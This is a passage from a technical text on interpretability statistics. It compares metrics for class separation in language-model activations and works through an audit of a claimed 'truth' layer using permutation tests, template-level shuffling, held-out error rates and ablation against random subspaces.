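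This doesn't conflict with the earlier result from Lee and colleagues, who removed the difference between the class means rather than the direction of a trained probe.

Comparison with random subspaces is essential when a test removes many dimensions. For bracket depth, Jiang removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing random subspaces of that size reduced performance by 31% to 64%. Even a large, specific drop shows only that the model depends on something in the removed directions, not that the probe's label describes it correctly.

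### Which test suits which metric

| Metric | Main assumption | Typical false result | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya distance or KL divergence from fitted Gaussians | Gaussian classes and far more examples than dimensions | Large distance caused by sampling error or a few outliers | Permutation test for sampling error; a classifier's mistakes on new examples for outliers |
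| Plug-in Mahalanobis separation | Accurate means and covariance | Wide separation between identical classes | Cross-fitting or a permutation test |
| Gap along a direction chosen with the labels | The direction does not depend on the plotted examples | Two clean clusters made from noise | Projection of new examples |
| MMD | Exchangeable examples | A significant difference too small to matter | Classifier accuracy on new examples |
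| Held-out probe accuracy | Independent test examples and a layer fixed in advance | High score from shared templates or the best of many layers | Grouped splits, and a permutation test that repeats the choice of layer |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate of the Bayes error | Close neighbours | Well-separated classes that seem to overlap | Planted separation of known size |
| Any of these | The classes differ only in the concept | Topic or format mistaken for the concept | Text-only classifiers and matched pairs |

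### A worked audit

Suppose a researcher claims that layer 20 of a 40-layer model represents truth, based on 200 true and 200 false statements. At each layer, they reduced the activations to 50 principal components, fitted a Gaussian to each class and computed the Bhattacharyya distance. Layer 20 had the largest distance, 2.05. This corresponds to a Bhattacharyya coefficient of 0.129, so the researcher concludes that an ideal classifier would be wrong at most 6.4% of the time.

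A permutation test at layer 20 shows that most of the apparent separation is bias. Two identical Gaussian classes of this size have an expected distance of about 1.9, so shuffled labels should give about the same distance, with a standard deviation of about 0.075. The real labels give a distance only slightly higher, with a p-value of about 0.03. Gaussian surrogates would show the same bias. Hai and Li's cross-fitting would not be enough here, because it corrects the mean term, which contributes only 0.07 of the 1.9.

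The p-value of 0.03 is not corrected for choosing the layer with the largest distance out of 40. If the layers were independent, the largest distance on shuffled labels would average about 2.07, and a value of 2.05 or more would occur about 70% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the correct p-value is between 0.03 and 0.7. Repeating the search across all 40 layers for each shuffle gives that p-value. The measured distance is probably not evidence of separation.

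If the distance had been 2.6, larger than every shuffled maximum, chance would be an unlikely explanation, provided the statements are exchangeable. But if the statements come from eight templates, four for each class, the researcher must shuffle whole templates instead of individual statements. Only 35 distinct divisions are then possible, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.029, which is modest evidence at best.

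Outliers could also produce the distance. If two false statements contain a symbol that causes huge activations, the permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.5, because half of all shuffles put both in the same class. If ten false statements contain it, the p-value is about 0.002. The classes do differ in that case, but if the other 95% of false statements have the same distribution as the true ones, the Bayes error is still at least 47.5%.

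Counting a classifier's mistakes on new statements would reveal the outlier problem. Suppose a classifier fixed in advance makes 40 mistakes on 200 new statements from unseen templates. Its true error rate is then below about 25%, with 95% confidence. The separation is real, but much weaker than originally claimed.

The researcher also needs a text-only classifier and matched pairs of statements to rule out a confound. Comparing the model with an untrained copy, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends, can't replace these checks. Even if the separation passes all these tests, the model may not use it. To test that, the researcher would have to remove directions until a refitted probe fails, then compare the damage with that from removing random subspaces.

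A non-significant distance doesn't show that the model fails to represent truth. Planting a known difference between the class means shows how large a difference the test could miss. Even at a single layer chosen in advance, the means must be about 0.9 standard deviations apart within the 50 components for the distance to have a 50% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. An ideal classifier could label about two thirds of examples correctly at that separation. Testing only the mean term lowers the required separation to about 0.45 standard deviations, because it leaves out the noise in the covariances, but it would miss a concept that changes only the spread of the activations.
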